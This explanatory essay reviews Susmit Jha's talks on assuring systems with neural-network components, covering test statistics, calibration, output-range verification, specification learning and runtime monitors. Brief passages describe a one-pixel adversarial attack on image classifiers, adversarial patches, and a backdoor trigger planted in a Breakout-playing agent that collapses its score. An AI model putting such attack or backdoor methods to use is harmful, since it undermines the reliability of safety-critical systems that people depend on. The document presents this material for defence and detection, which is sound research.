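# Susmit Jha's talks on the limits of machine-learning assurance

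## Who Susmit Jha is and what it means to assure a learned system

Susmit Jha is a computer scientist who studies how engineers can establish that a system with learned parts is safe enough to depend on. The learned part is typically a neural network, a program that acquires its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions. Engineers increasingly use such networks in cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a mistake can kill someone. In talks from 2019 to 2026, Jha has argued that a deep network (one with many layers) does not by itself provide the evidence these uses require. He argues that this evidence must come partly from formal specifications (requirements precise enough for a program to check), symbolic reasoning and well-measured uncertainty.

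### Career and talks

The combination goes back to Jha's doctorate, which he finished at the University of California, Berkeley in 2011. His thesis was about getting computers to write programs and controllers. Jha's page *Susmit Jha* describes the method as joining induction (generalising from examples) to deduction (proving things from premises). A deductive tool generates examples, a learning algorithm generalises from them to a candidate design, and deduction then proves or disproves the candidate. An assumption about the form of the answer keeps the search manageable. The later talks apply a similar split between learning and checking to neural networks, though a weaker, statistical check often replaces the proof.

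Jha joined Intel in January 2012, United Technologies' research centre in Berkeley in December 2014, and SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, in October 2016. At SRI he came to lead the group on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic. In August 2025 he moved to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, as a programme manager. DARPA's *Susmit Jha* lists the agency among the funders of his SRI research. He has therefore been both a DARPA-funded researcher and a DARPA manager, which matters for the 2026 slides because they argue a case and also present a programme to researchers who may want its money.

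Jha co-founded P-1 AI, which is trying to build what he calls an engineering AGI (artificial general intelligence). He expects AI to have its largest effect by amplifying human ingenuity, so he is not a sceptic about AI in general.

The talks are these:

- 2019, 12th Workshop on Numerical Software Verification: a tutorial, *TRINITY: Trust, Resilience and Interpretability of AI*. Paper and slides.
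- 2019, a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems, attached to the CAV conference on computer-aided verification: *Logic Extraction for Explainable AI*. Paper and slides.
- June 2022, a lecture whose slides are on SRI's formal-methods site: Jha's *Building Trustworthy, Resilient and Interpretable AI*. Slides.
- 16–18 April 2023, INFORMS Business Analytics Conference, Aurora, Colorado: *Neuro-symbolic Learning with Large Foundation Models*. Abstract, in INFORMS's *Susmit Jha* (2023).
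- July 2023, Design Automation Conference: Jha's *Lightning Talk* (2023), on his Trinity architecture. Two-page paper.
- 12 May 2025, High Confidence Software and Systems Conference (HCSS): Jha's *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models* (2025). Slides.
- Undated, probably late May 2025, SRI's Summer School on Formal Techniques: Jha's *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI*. Slides.
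- May 2026, HCSS again, which the Science of Security Virtual Organization's *HCSS 2026 Program Agenda* (2026) puts on 11–13 May: Jha's *Keynote*, on groups of AI agents that organise themselves. Abstract, and slides under the title *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*.
- 29 May 2026, a DARPA briefing for researchers who might bid for the programme: slides with the same title.

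The summer-school slides appear to date from late May 2025. They list a paper as accepted at UAI 2025, a conference on uncertainty in AI, while the slides from 12 May list the same work as under submission. They also give Jha's employer as SRI, which he had left by August. *2025 Summer School on Formal Techniques* (Shankar, 2025) gives the school's dates as 24–30 May, but that announcement came out in January, before the organisers had named the invited speakers.

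Sumit Kumar Jha, a researcher now at the University of Florida, has a very similar name to Susmit Jha, works on the same subjects and is his frequent co-author. The Science of Security Virtual Organization's *HCSS 2025 Program Agenda* (2025) lists the two men as speaking two days apart. The HCSS talk *Intrinsic AI Assurance* is Sumit Jha's and does not belong on the list of Susmit Jha's talks.

### What assurance asks for

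Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. The justification is the most important part of this definition. A passenger may trust an autopilot because it has never failed on any flight she took, but a regulator wants to know why it will not fail on future flights.

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA researcher Goodloe describes how civil aviation does this for ordinary software. Engineers begin with requirements and an analysis of hazards and failure modes. From these they derive a specification that if condition ψ holds when the program starts, condition φ must hold when it ends. They then trace each piece of the design back to a requirement. They also test the program and measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Under the guidelines for the most critical aircraft software,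 every decision in the program, and every condition inside a decision, should take each of its possible outcomes at least once during testing.

Most of this does not work for a learning-enabled component, meaning a part of a larger system that engineers trained on data instead of programming by hand. There may be no specification φ. Goodloe asks what would constitute a specification of a hummingbird when the developer of a bird classifier has only many gigabytes of pictures. Measures of test coverage lose their meaning too, because it is easy to choose test images that activate every neuron in a network, and engineers learn very little by doing so. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, describe the same gap between high-level requirements and what is inside a network, so researchers at NASA's Ames centre still regarded it as an obstacle in November 2025.

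### How much a test score can establish

That leaves testing in the machine-learning sense. Developers hold back part of their data, train the model on the rest, and report how often it is right on the part it has not seen. Models have improved enormously by this measure. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) shows the error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, falling from 26 percent to under 3. Such a score is evidence, but it falls short of assurance in several ways.

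One problem with an accuracy score is that it is an average, which can hide a bad result on something rare. In an example from Jha's 2022 slides, a standard image classifier correctly identified 88.65 percent of objects in street scenes but only 57.24 percent of bicycles. When the experimenters covered 30 percent of each object, overall accuracy fell only to 83.24 percent, while accuracy on bicycles fell to 12.52 percent. Bicycles made up about 1 percent of the objects, so a classifier that missed all of them could still score about 99 percent. Reporting results by class fixes this problem, but only for classes that someone has thought to measure separately.

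Another is arithmetic. Suppose a component fails with unknown probability p on each trial, and it gets through n independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that the run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

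If a vision system makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images, the upper bound on its error rate is 3 in 10,000. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the perfect score is compatible with about eleven errors an hour. The errors would come in clumps because successive images resemble each other, but the scale is right. For catastrophic failures, aviation uses a limit on the order of one in a billion hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is more than three centuries for a thousand machines running day and night.

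This is why Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that when people need very high confidence, testing is not enough and engineers must also thoroughly understand how the system works inside. Rushby is an SRI colleague who has written papers with Jha, so this is hardly independent support for Jha's position. But the arithmetic is the same whoever does it, and Goodloe reaches much the same conclusion from certification practice.

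The best case for statistics would be a large fleet of driverless cars with a good record. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's robotaxis have covered 270 million miles with a fifth as many injury crashes as comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. Outsiders could dispute which human drivers count as comparable. But injury crashes are common enough that their rate can be estimated fairly well from 270 million miles, and a gap that large would remain even with a fair amount of error in the comparison. Anyone who claims that operating experience can never support confidence in a system with learned parts would have to explain why this record doesn't.

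The same mileage provides much weaker evidence about rarer events. If a particular kind of accident had not happened in 270 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its rate of 3 divided by 270 million, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles. A single occurrence would raise the 3 to about 4.7. The fleet would have to drive 2.7 billion miles without such an accident to lower the bound tenfold.

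The calculation also assumes that every mile is a draw from the same process. A new city or a first winter changes the driving conditions, and a software update changes the car. Strictly, the count then starts again unless someone can argue, on grounds other than the miles driven, that the change made no difference.

Also, somebody has to decide to let the first cars onto the road before any of the 270 million miles have been driven. Those miles would be driven by whole vehicles, with a great deal of engineering around the learned parts, so they would not measure a neural network on its own.

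### Unfamiliar inputs and misplaced confidence

Jha's talks focus less on sample size than on how models handle out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data they learned from. The 2022 slides give the example of a lane detector whose training data included only light precipitation and which fails in heavy rain. The slides distinguish new kinds of object from familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings. Either can make a classifier fail even if it did well on held-out data, because held-out data normally come from the same collection as the training data.

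The National Academies' report gives a clear example from drone racing. Researchers trained a drone controller by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for doing well), and it beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the drones. Training for one course is an extreme form of specialisation, so we can't infer from this case how often the same thing happens elsewhere. But it does show that a system's superb and genuine result on one task can fail to carry over to a slightly different one.

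Failures on unusual inputs would be easier to manage if the model's output indicated how uncertain it was. A classifier usually gives each answer a softmax value, a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. But Jha pointed out in 2022 that networks make wrong predictions with high softmax values, and by 2025 he had extended this criticism to generative models, both small and large.

The property that is missing here is calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of all the answers that a calibrated model gives with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent are correct. A common measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

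ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − confidence|

If a model gives 100 answers, all at 90 percent confidence, and 70 are right, the answers form one group with an error of |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. If it then gives 100 more at 60 percent confidence and 60 are right, the second group's error is zero. The overall error drops to 0.10, although the first 100 answers are as overconfident as before.

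So a low calibration error can hide a badly calibrated group, just as a high accuracy score can hide failures on bicycles. It doesn't imply competence either. A program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and always reports 50 percent confidence is almost perfectly calibrated but useless. And because engineers compute the error on a particular set of data, a low value doesn't guarantee good calibration on out-of-distribution inputs, where accurate uncertainty estimates would help most.

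### What Jha claims

Despite all this, Jha does not rule out certifying a system that contains a deep network. In his 2022 slides, he asks for predictable behaviour from the system as a whole, but allows that behaviour to vary because the surroundings are uncertain. He writes, "Can use unpredictable components, if larger architecture ensures predictability". His example is a predictable monitor that guards an unpredictable component, and he cites ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft that already takes a similar approach.

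The claim is therefore about where the evidence comes from. A network's test scores are not enough, and in the 2023 abstract Jha adds that greater size has not solved the problem, since large models still produce made-up facts. This addition is an empirical claim about the models of the time, and better models could weaken it. The architectural part of the claim is more durable, but it is more demanding than it may sound, because a monitor can only enforce a limit that someone has stated, and it is far from obvious how to state one for a component trained on pictures of pedestrians.

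## The 2019 tutorial: writing down what a neural network must do

Jha gave both of his 2019 talks in July, and they share many slides. In *TRINITY* (2019), he begins with networks that had reached human-level scores on standard tests of image and speech recognition. He then describes a 2017 attack that changes only one pixel of a picture. It pushed 70.97 percent of natural images into at least one wrong class chosen by the attacker, and the networks' confidence in the wrong answer averaged 97.47 percent. These figures are for 2017 networks and don't indicate the error rates of today's image models. In *Logic Extraction for Explainable AI* (2019), Jha summarizes the contrast as "Statistically good doesn't mean logically/conceptually good".

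The rest of the tutorial is mostly about how to state what "logically good" means for a particular network, and how to check it. (It also covers detecting attacks by how far an input lies from the training data, an early version of the monitoring he emphasised later.)

### Contracts and output ranges

An assume/guarantee contract promises something about a component's output as long as its inputs behave. For a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and output y, it has the form:

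if l₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ u₁ and l₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ u₂, then l ≤ y ≤ u.

Whoever designs the rest of the system can rely on the contract and ignore what happens inside the network. This works best for controllers. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that might command a car's throttle beyond its rated limit. That specification is easy to write because the engineers already know the limit.

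To prove a contract, one has to find the range of outputs that the network can produce. Take this tiny network, with both inputs between 0 and 1:

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂)

The function relu, a standard building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Interval arithmetic bounds y quickly by bounding each term separately. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, relu(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1. The other term, relu(x₂), also lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of [0, 2] for the sum.

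But y can never get near 2, because relu(x₁ − x₂) is large only when x₂ is small. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the x₂ terms cancel and y = x₁. Otherwise relu(x₁ − x₂) is zero and y = x₂. So y is the larger of the two inputs, and its exact range is [0, 1]. If the contract required y ≤ 1.5, interval arithmetic would fail to prove it even though it is true.

The exact answer came from splitting the problem into cases by which relus were on or off. Two relus give at most four cases, but a hundred give up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Proving even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

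Sherlock, the tool that Jha developed with Dutta and others, tries to avoid most of this work. To find the highest output, it does the following:

1. Pick a random allowed input.
2. Hold the on/off pattern fixed. The network is then a linear function, so a linear program quickly finds the best input with that pattern. Follow the slope into a neighbouring pattern and repeat until the output stops rising, at some value u.
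3. Search the whole set of allowed inputs for one with an output of at least u + δ, where δ is a small tolerance (0.001 in the experiments).
4. If there is such an input, return to step 2 from there. If there is none, report u + δ as the upper bound.

Step 3 supplies the proof. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here each relu gets a switch t that is either 0 or 1. To express z = relu(a), Sherlock gives the solver four constraints, in which M is a large constant:

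z ≥ a, z ≤ a + M·t, z ≥ 0, z ≤ M·(1 − t)

Setting t = 0 forces z = a, and setting t = 1 forces z = 0. The solver may have to try many settings of the switches, so Sherlock uses fast local search to climb as far as it can before calling the solver. Each return to step 2 raises u by at least δ, so the process must end. Dutta and colleagues prove that the reported bound is never too low and is too high by at most δ.

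In the tiny network, suppose Sherlock starts at x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.6. Only relu(x₂) is on, so y = x₂ and the linear program raises x₂ to 1. The solver then finds no input with an output of 1.001 or more, and Sherlock reports 1.001.

### How large a network Sherlock could handle

In 2017, Sherlock's success depended heavily on how densely a network's neurons were connected. Dutta and colleagues tested it on random networks of 250 neurons, with a limit of 20 minutes for each. It solved 99 out of 100 networks when about 5 percent of the possible connections were present, but none when half were. Sherlock took just under ten minutes to solve a trained network with 1,500 neurons but only two inputs.

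*Sherlock* (Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, 2019) reports results for 16 trained networks with between 100 and 6,845 neurons. On a single processor core, Sherlock took less than three and a half minutes on the largest network but almost six hours on one with 3,822 neurons, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. The mixed-integer solver on its own timed out on both. Reluplex, a rival tool, finished six of the 16, but it was designed to answer yes-or-no questions and needed an extra search to find ranges, so the comparison favours Sherlock.

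None of the 16 networks had more than four inputs. That is enough for some controllers, but a small photograph has thousands of pixels. In 2017 the team proved a result about an image of a handwritten 5. They let the pixels in a 5-by-10 block in one corner vary, and Sherlock showed that the network's score for "5" would always be at least 9.62, while no other digit could score above 5.71. The proof covers infinitely many images, but they differ only in that block.

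A bound on one command doesn't establish that the whole machine is safe. Jha therefore alternated between calculating the range of commands the network can give and the range of states the machine can then reach. Dutta and colleagues used this method to prove that a set of simulated systems always arrived in a goal region within finitely many steps. Such a proof depends on the mathematical model of the machine as well as on the network. Still, Jha and his co-authors thought it better to find faults this way than to rely on monitoring during operation. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018), which Jha wrote with Dutta and others, objects that monitoring can add significant overhead and may not allow a graceful recovery. Jha gave monitors a much bigger role three years after the tutorial.

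Verification tools have developed a good deal since then. *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, a set of slides from 2022, reports a robustness proof for VGG16, a large image classifier, that took about ten minutes on one core but covered only perturbations of up to 2 × 10⁻⁸. Several startups now work on verification, and a verification library is available for MATLAB, a common engineering program. Yet Wing (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, still considered several problems in the formal verification of AI unsolved. A faster solver also would not close the gap that Mavridou and colleagues described between requirements and networks.

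### Where specifications come from

Jha raised this problem himself in the tutorial, where one slide contains only the question "Where do we get specifications from?" His example is driving, and he notes that driving safely takes more than obeying the traffic rules. If nobody can write down everything a good driver does, perhaps a program can extract some of it from recordings.

The extracted rules need a language, and Jha uses signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities change over time. It adds two main operators to ordinary logic: G for "always" and F for "eventually". One formula from the tutorial is

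G (torque ≥ 0 → F[0,10] (turn angle ≥ 90)).

In words, whenever the torque on the wheel is at least 0, the turn angle must reach 90 within 10 units of time.

*TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that learns such formulas from good examples alone, because bad examples are hard to get. A working car produces few of them, and deliberately looking for them on a road is dangerous. A person gives the tool a template, which is a formula with some of its numbers left blank, and the tool fills in the blanks.

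Good examples alone leave too many possible answers. Suppose a signal's lowest value is 2, and the template is "the signal is always at least p". Then p = 1 gives a true but loose rule, p = 2 gives a tight one, and p = 2.1 gives a false one. Robustness, the usual measure of how well a signal satisfies a formula, is r = 2 − p here. Maximising r would be a mistake, because p = −100 scores far higher than p = 2. Minimising its absolute value is risky too, because the false rule at p = 2.1 scores 0.1, which is better than the score of 1 for the true rule at p = 1. The absolute value also has a sharp corner at the best point, which causes trouble for optimisers that follow slopes.

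TeLEx instead maximises a smooth function with a peak just on the true side of the boundary:

θ(r) = 1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

The user picks β, which controls how sharp the peak is. With β = 10, the false rule p = 2.1 scores −0.72 and the loose rule p = 1 scores 0.63. The score peaks at about 2.24, near p = 1.76, so the learned rule is true but still a little loose. A larger β moves the peak closer to 2 but makes the optimisation numerically less stable. For blanks that stand for times, TeLEx favours long windows for "always" and short ones for "eventually", because these make the rule stricter.

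Jha's slides describe 220 GB of data from an instrumented 2016 Lincoln MKZ on El Camino Real, a main road in the San Francisco Bay Area. The published experiment used very little of this. Jha and colleagues took one snippet of 221 seconds, with 13,205 samples, and ignored the camera images. They wrote five templates, and TeLEx filled one blank in each:

| Template | Learned value |
| --- | --- |
| When the steering angle is beyond ±0.2, speed is at most … | 22.01 |
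| When the torque is beyond ±1.6, speed is at most … | 23.64 |
| When the angle is 0.06 or more, torque is at least … | −1.06 |
| When the angle is −0.06 or less, torque is at most … | 1.25 |
| When the torque is 0 or less, the angle soon falls to at most … | 0.01 |

Each took between 5 and 47 seconds on a modest computer. People supplied most of the content, though. They decided that speed in a turn mattered, that a turn starts at an angle of 0.2, and that the speed limit should lie between 15 and 25, and TeLEx calculated the exact limit of 22.01.

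The tutorial includes another method for learning specifications, one that tolerates imperfect examples, which Jha published with Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and others in 2018. An agent, Alice, moves around a grid where she must avoid fire, eventually recharge, and dry off before recharging if she has touched water. An observer, Bob, must infer these rules by watching her. With four colours of square and ten time steps, there are 2²⁰ possible colour histories and therefore 2 to the power 2²⁰ possible specifications, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

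Bob's method compares how often Alice satisfies a candidate rule, p, with how often random movement would satisfy it, q. The score for a rule that Alice satisfies more often than chance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two rates are:

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If Alice avoids fire 90 percent of the time and random movement does so 20 percent of the time, the score is about 1.15. A rule that everyone always satisfies scores 0, so Bob doesn't learn trivial rules. The score deals with the looseness problem without requiring Alice to be perfect, but calculating it requires a model of random movement, which is easier to get for a grid than for a road like El Camino Real.

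### Explaining a single decision

The companion talk applies logic to decisions a system has already made. Jha imagines a passenger who asks why the car took the San Mateo bridge instead of the Bay Bridge. A good answer is short, such as "there was an accident on the approach". He looks for such an answer as a Boolean formula, which combines true-or-false facts with "and", "or" and "not". The abstract of *Trust, Resilience and Interpretability of AI Models* (2019), the paper that accompanied the tutorial, mentions reverse engineering models, but the slides state the more modest aim of explaining one decision at a time.

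The method treats the system as a black box that can be run on chosen inputs. Its main assumption is that only a few facts matter. Jha's example has seven facts, each 0 or 1. The outcome is true for 0001101 and false for 0011010, which differ in four places. The method next tests an input halfway between them, 0001110. The outcome is true, so it must change somewhere between this input and 0011010, which differ in two places. The next halfway input, 0011110, also gives true. It differs from 0011010 only in the fifth place, so the fifth fact matters.

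To find the other facts that matter, the algorithm repeats the search with the fifth fact fixed at 0 and then at 1. When random sampling stops turning up differences, the list is probably complete. If the list contains only two facts, there are 16 possible formulas, and a few more runs identify the right one.

Let n be the number of candidate facts, k the number that matter, and κ the desired confidence. Jha's slide gives the number of runs as growing like 2ᵏ · ln(n/(1 − κ)). The full proof in *Explaining AI Decisions Using Efficient Methods for Learning Sparse Boolean Formulae* (Jha, Sahai and colleagues, 2018) has 2²ᵏ in place of 2ᵏ. With four relevant facts, that factor is 256 instead of 16. Either way, the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of n, so irrelevant candidates add few runs, while each extra relevant fact doubles the number under the slide's formula and quadruples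 it under the proof's.

According to the slides, the method scales to about 200 variables, and the paper broadly supports this. In one test, the method explained why a route planner had avoided part of a 50-by-50 map with 177 obstacles. It took 48 runs and about two minutes to identify two obstacles as the reason. The slides list 2,500 variables for this test, but that is the number of map squares that could appear in a question. A test with four robots used 78 facts about doors, and the method took seven runs to identify one door, closed at the third time step, as the cause. In the largest test, with 576 variables, the method explained why a program had read a handwritten 4 as a 9. That program compared images with their nearest neighbours, so the result provides little information about deep networks.

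The confidence κ applies to inputs in which every combination of facts is equally likely, and real maps are not like that. In *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026), Marques-Silva criticises many explanation methods for offering no formal guarantee and recommends logic-based methods that give rigorous explanations. Jha's method produces a logical formula, but its guarantee is statistical.

### Objections and replies

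A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. If Sherlock proves that a braking network always gives a command between 0 and 1, the result is useful, but a network that never brakes would also satisfy that property.

Perception also raises Goodloe's hummingbird problem, since "this is a pedestrian" has no simple formula over pixels. Jha's work offers two ways around this. One is to prove that small changes to a picture don't change its label, as with the handwritten 5. This avoids defining a 5, but somebody has to supply the right label, and the proof covers only that picture. The other is to write the requirement for the whole vehicle and treat perception as an uncertain input. For instance, the vehicle must stay clear of obstacles with at least a stated probability. This seems to me the better approach, but it depends on the perception system reporting accurate probabilities.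 From 2023, Jha also tried specifications written in terms of human concepts.

Rules learned from good driving have a different weakness, which is that they may not suit situations missing from the examples. Udacity, the company that released the Lincoln data, says the drives in a related file took place on a sunny afternoon and an evening, with the driver trying to stay in one lane. A speed limit learned from trips like these could be too high for a wet road. It could also be too low for an emergency, because a tight rule forbids anything the driver didn't do.

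Later research has answered part of this. The 2019 journal version of *TeLEx* can build a formula's structure, so a person no longer has to supply the whole template. Others have continued to use only good examples, as in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022). Bad examples would help locate the boundary, but they don't guarantee an answer. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) shows that, for the timed formulas it studies, a formula separating good from bad recordings exists only if a timed automaton (a simple machine with clocks) can also separate them.

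The best thing about a learned rule is probably that people can read it. An engineer who sees "at most 22.01" can ask about rain, add recordings and run TeLEx again within a minute. A missing rule is harder to notice. If no child ran into the road during those 221 seconds, none of the five formulas will mention children.

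## The 2022 lecture: monitors that know when a model should not be trusted

Engineers produce Sherlock's proofs and TeLEx's rules before a system goes into use. In the June 2022 lecture, Jha turned to checks that run during operation. He first asked how to decide whether to trust a trained model on a particular new input. A runtime monitor is a separate component that makes this decision and flags the inputs or outputs that nobody should rely on.

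### Why the monitor has to learn too

A monitor can be very simple. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position and steer it back, whatever the onboard neural network is doing.

A car on a city street has no such simple limit. To judge what the car is doing, a monitor needs a model of the car's surroundings. Jha argues that it should use the car's own sensors, because there is no reason to give the car worse sensors than its monitor. The monitor will also need learned components to interpret the sensor data. If conventional software could do that well enough, the designers wouldn't have needed a neural network for the car. A cruder monitor would also raise many false alarms. So Jha asks, at the bottom of his slide, how the monitor's learned components differ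 from the ones they check.

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) discusses the problem in more detail. It distinguishes independent monitors, such as automatic emergency braking, from integrated monitors, which check the car's plan several steps ahead. It endorses independent monitors for last-second protection, but these can conflict with the plan. For example, if the car swings wide to pass a cyclist, an independent lane-keeping system might steer it back towards the cyclist.

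An integrated monitor avoids such conflicts, but it needs a model of the world almost as detailed as the car's. A second perception system built only for the monitor would be expensive and would probably get less development and testing than the first. So Jha and colleagues let the monitor use the car's own model, or one built from much the same sensors and software, and concentrate on making that model reliable. They require that any plan that is safe in the model also be safe in the world. The model can therefore include hazards that don't exist, but it must not omit real ones.

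### Prediction errors as a warning

Perception software usually works upwards, from sensor readings to a list of objects. Jha and colleagues reverse this by having the model predict what each sensor's software should report next. The software then returns the difference between the prediction and what it found. A small difference leads to a small update, while a large one is a "surprise", which may come from a faulty sensor, a misread image or an unexpected event on the road. This resembles predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that higher brain areas predict the activity of lower ones, which pass up only the errors.

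The Uber crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows what this might improve. The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the car killed her, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it stopped using her tracking history, so it never correctly predicted her path. A system that carried its model forward should have treated the changes as prediction errors about a single object.

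In Jha and colleagues' design, a second, slower level then responds to the surprise by reasoning with general knowledge. In their example, a car on a freeway is following a van that has a bicycle painted on the back. As the car gets closer, the object detector reports a bicycle. The second level applies the rule that bicycles aren't allowed on the freeway and keeps the label "van". It can also add "ghosts" to the model, such as a vehicle that might be hidden behind a truck, so that the car avoids any move that would be dangerous if the ghost were real.

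According to the paper, this kind of reasoning only makes the model more cautious, so mistakes in it can't make the car less safe. That is plausible for ghosts but wrong for the van, where the rule removes a possible bicycle from the model. People do sometimes cycle where they shouldn't, so the same rule could remove a real cyclist.

Errors that cause no surprise are a bigger problem. Suppose the detectors cannot detect red cars. The system's model of the world will then contain no red cars, and the sensor readings will match its predictions until the crash. Jha and colleagues propose finding such faults during development by driving a few million miles in simulation and comparing the system's model with the simulated world. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) says the safety argument must cover both these misperceptions and the safe handling of surprises. It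 adds that ambiguity and novelty, as well as surprise, should trigger the slower level.

The 2020 paper contains no mathematics and no experiments, and Jha and colleagues themselves call it "purely conceptual".

### The layers of Trinity

By 2022, Jha had a more concrete design, which he called Trinity. Each layer checks the ones below it against a wider context or more abstract concepts:

- **L0** is the network that needs guarding. It gives a probability for each class of object and an explanation of its choice. Only the class labels are symbolic.
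- **L1** is a generative model, which estimates how probable a whole combination of input, explanation and class is. Again, only the labels are symbolic.
- **L2** is a graph neural network. The objects detected in each video frame become the nodes of a graph, and links between them carry the context. The graph is a symbolic description of the scene, but the network learns from data what to expect in it.
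- **L2′** learns logical rules and checks them during operation. This is the only layer whose reasoning is symbolic.

The slides show two versions of L1. The simpler one compresses an image, rebuilds it and measures the error. It had apparently learned from pictures of aircraft, and its average error was 848 for aircraft, 926 for vehicles and 965 for people, a difference that Jha describes as small. The other version, a normalizing flow, computes how likely an input is. Its average scores were 2.81, 3.06 and 3.72, where a higher score means a less familiar input. The groups look better separated here, but averages don't show how much they overlap, so we can't tell how many of the people an alarm would catch.

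Jha changed the layers over the next three years. In the 2023 lightning talk, he put large language models in the top layer. By the 2025 summer school, he had a layer of generative classifiers that recognise objects, a layer of large multimodal models, and logic programming at the top. The question from his 2022 slide applies again to the 2023 version, since a language model is also a learned component. Logic programming gives a clearer answer because people can read the rules, but the facts they apply to still come from the learned layers.

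The 2025 slides also explain how to measure surprise. Each layer outputs a probability for every possible answer, and the surprise is the distance between two layers' outputs. One suggested distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Jha had already used in 2019 to score learned rules. Suppose that context gives a 95 percent chance of a van and 5 percent of a bicycle. If the detector's output is 90 percent van and 10 percent bicycle, the divergence is only 0.02. If the output is 30 percent van and 70 percent bicycle, it is

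0.3 · ln(0.3/0.95) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.05) ≈ 1.50.

### The test on street scenes

Jha's main evidence for Trinity comes from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. His group compared Trinity with ResNet, the standard classifier whose trouble with bicycles came up earlier, on six classes of object, and then hid part of each object. The 2022 slides give these accuracies, in percent:

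| | Nothing hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, all objects | 88.65 | 83.24 | 79.17 |
| Trinity, all objects | 95.51 | 94.70 | 93.13 |
| Baseline, motorcycles | 61.31 | 20.90 | 12.48 |
| Trinity, motorcycles | 73.37 | 65.40 | 64.88 |
| Baseline, bicycles | 57.24 | 12.52 | 2.36 |
| Trinity, bicycles | 66.25 | 66.66 | 31.36 |

With half of each object hidden, the baseline loses about 9.5 points overall and Trinity loses 2.4. The baseline almost stops recognising bicycles, with a drop of 54.9 points, but bicycles make up only 1.04 percent of the samples, so they account for about 0.6 points of the overall loss. More than half of the baseline's loss comes from movable objects such as traffic cones, which make up over a fifth of the samples.

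Trinity does much better on bicycles, but it still misclassifies about two out of three when half of each is hidden.

These results come from Jha's own group, and Jha was still showing the same figures in 2025. They measure Trinity as a classifier. The table doesn't show how often a surprise raised an alarm when the answer was wrong, which is a monitor's job. The slide describes the experiment as a test of the graph network, so the results provide no evidence about the logical layer either.

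### When context misleads

Context helps a model recognize a half-hidden bicycle because bicycles usually appear in typical places, but it can mislead the model when an object is somewhere it doesn't belong. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022), which describes the graph network from the lecture, presents a way to detect such objects. The method labels each object once with its context and once without. If the labels differ, the object is probably out of place.

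A mismatch doesn't show which label is right, though. In the nuScenes test, the two methods must often have disagreed about half-hidden bicycles that were where bicycles belong, and the label made using context was more often correct. For a real cyclist on a freeway, the label made without context would be better. A safe system would have to slow down in both cases instead of accepting the label made using context.

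Better image models still have this problem. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five families of modern vision models on photographs in which objects appeared with either typical or unusual neighbours. Scores were 5 to 11 points lower with unusual neighbours. Larger models had a smaller gap, but more training data didn't narrow it. Changing which objects appeared together in the training images reduced the gap by up to 1.6 points on real photographs.

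Jha's group has also improved its detector. Jha reports that the graph network scored 73.29 on one set of out-of-context images, while a newer method built on foundation models (large models trained on broad data) scored 90.82. He says the newer method still fails on cases that need quantitative reasoning.

### Explanations as a check

Jha also describes a way to spot bad outputs using attributions, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the decision. He reports that attacks on a network tend to concentrate the attribution in a few places. If an attacker has stuck a patch on a picture to make the network answer "banana", masking a small share of the pixels with the highest attribution often changes the answer, which is a reason to trust that answer less.

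The same check can reveal backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. In one experiment, Jha and others planted a trigger in a program that played the video game Breakout. When the trigger appeared, the program's average score fell from 250 to 1 or 2. Attributions then showed where the trigger was on the screen.

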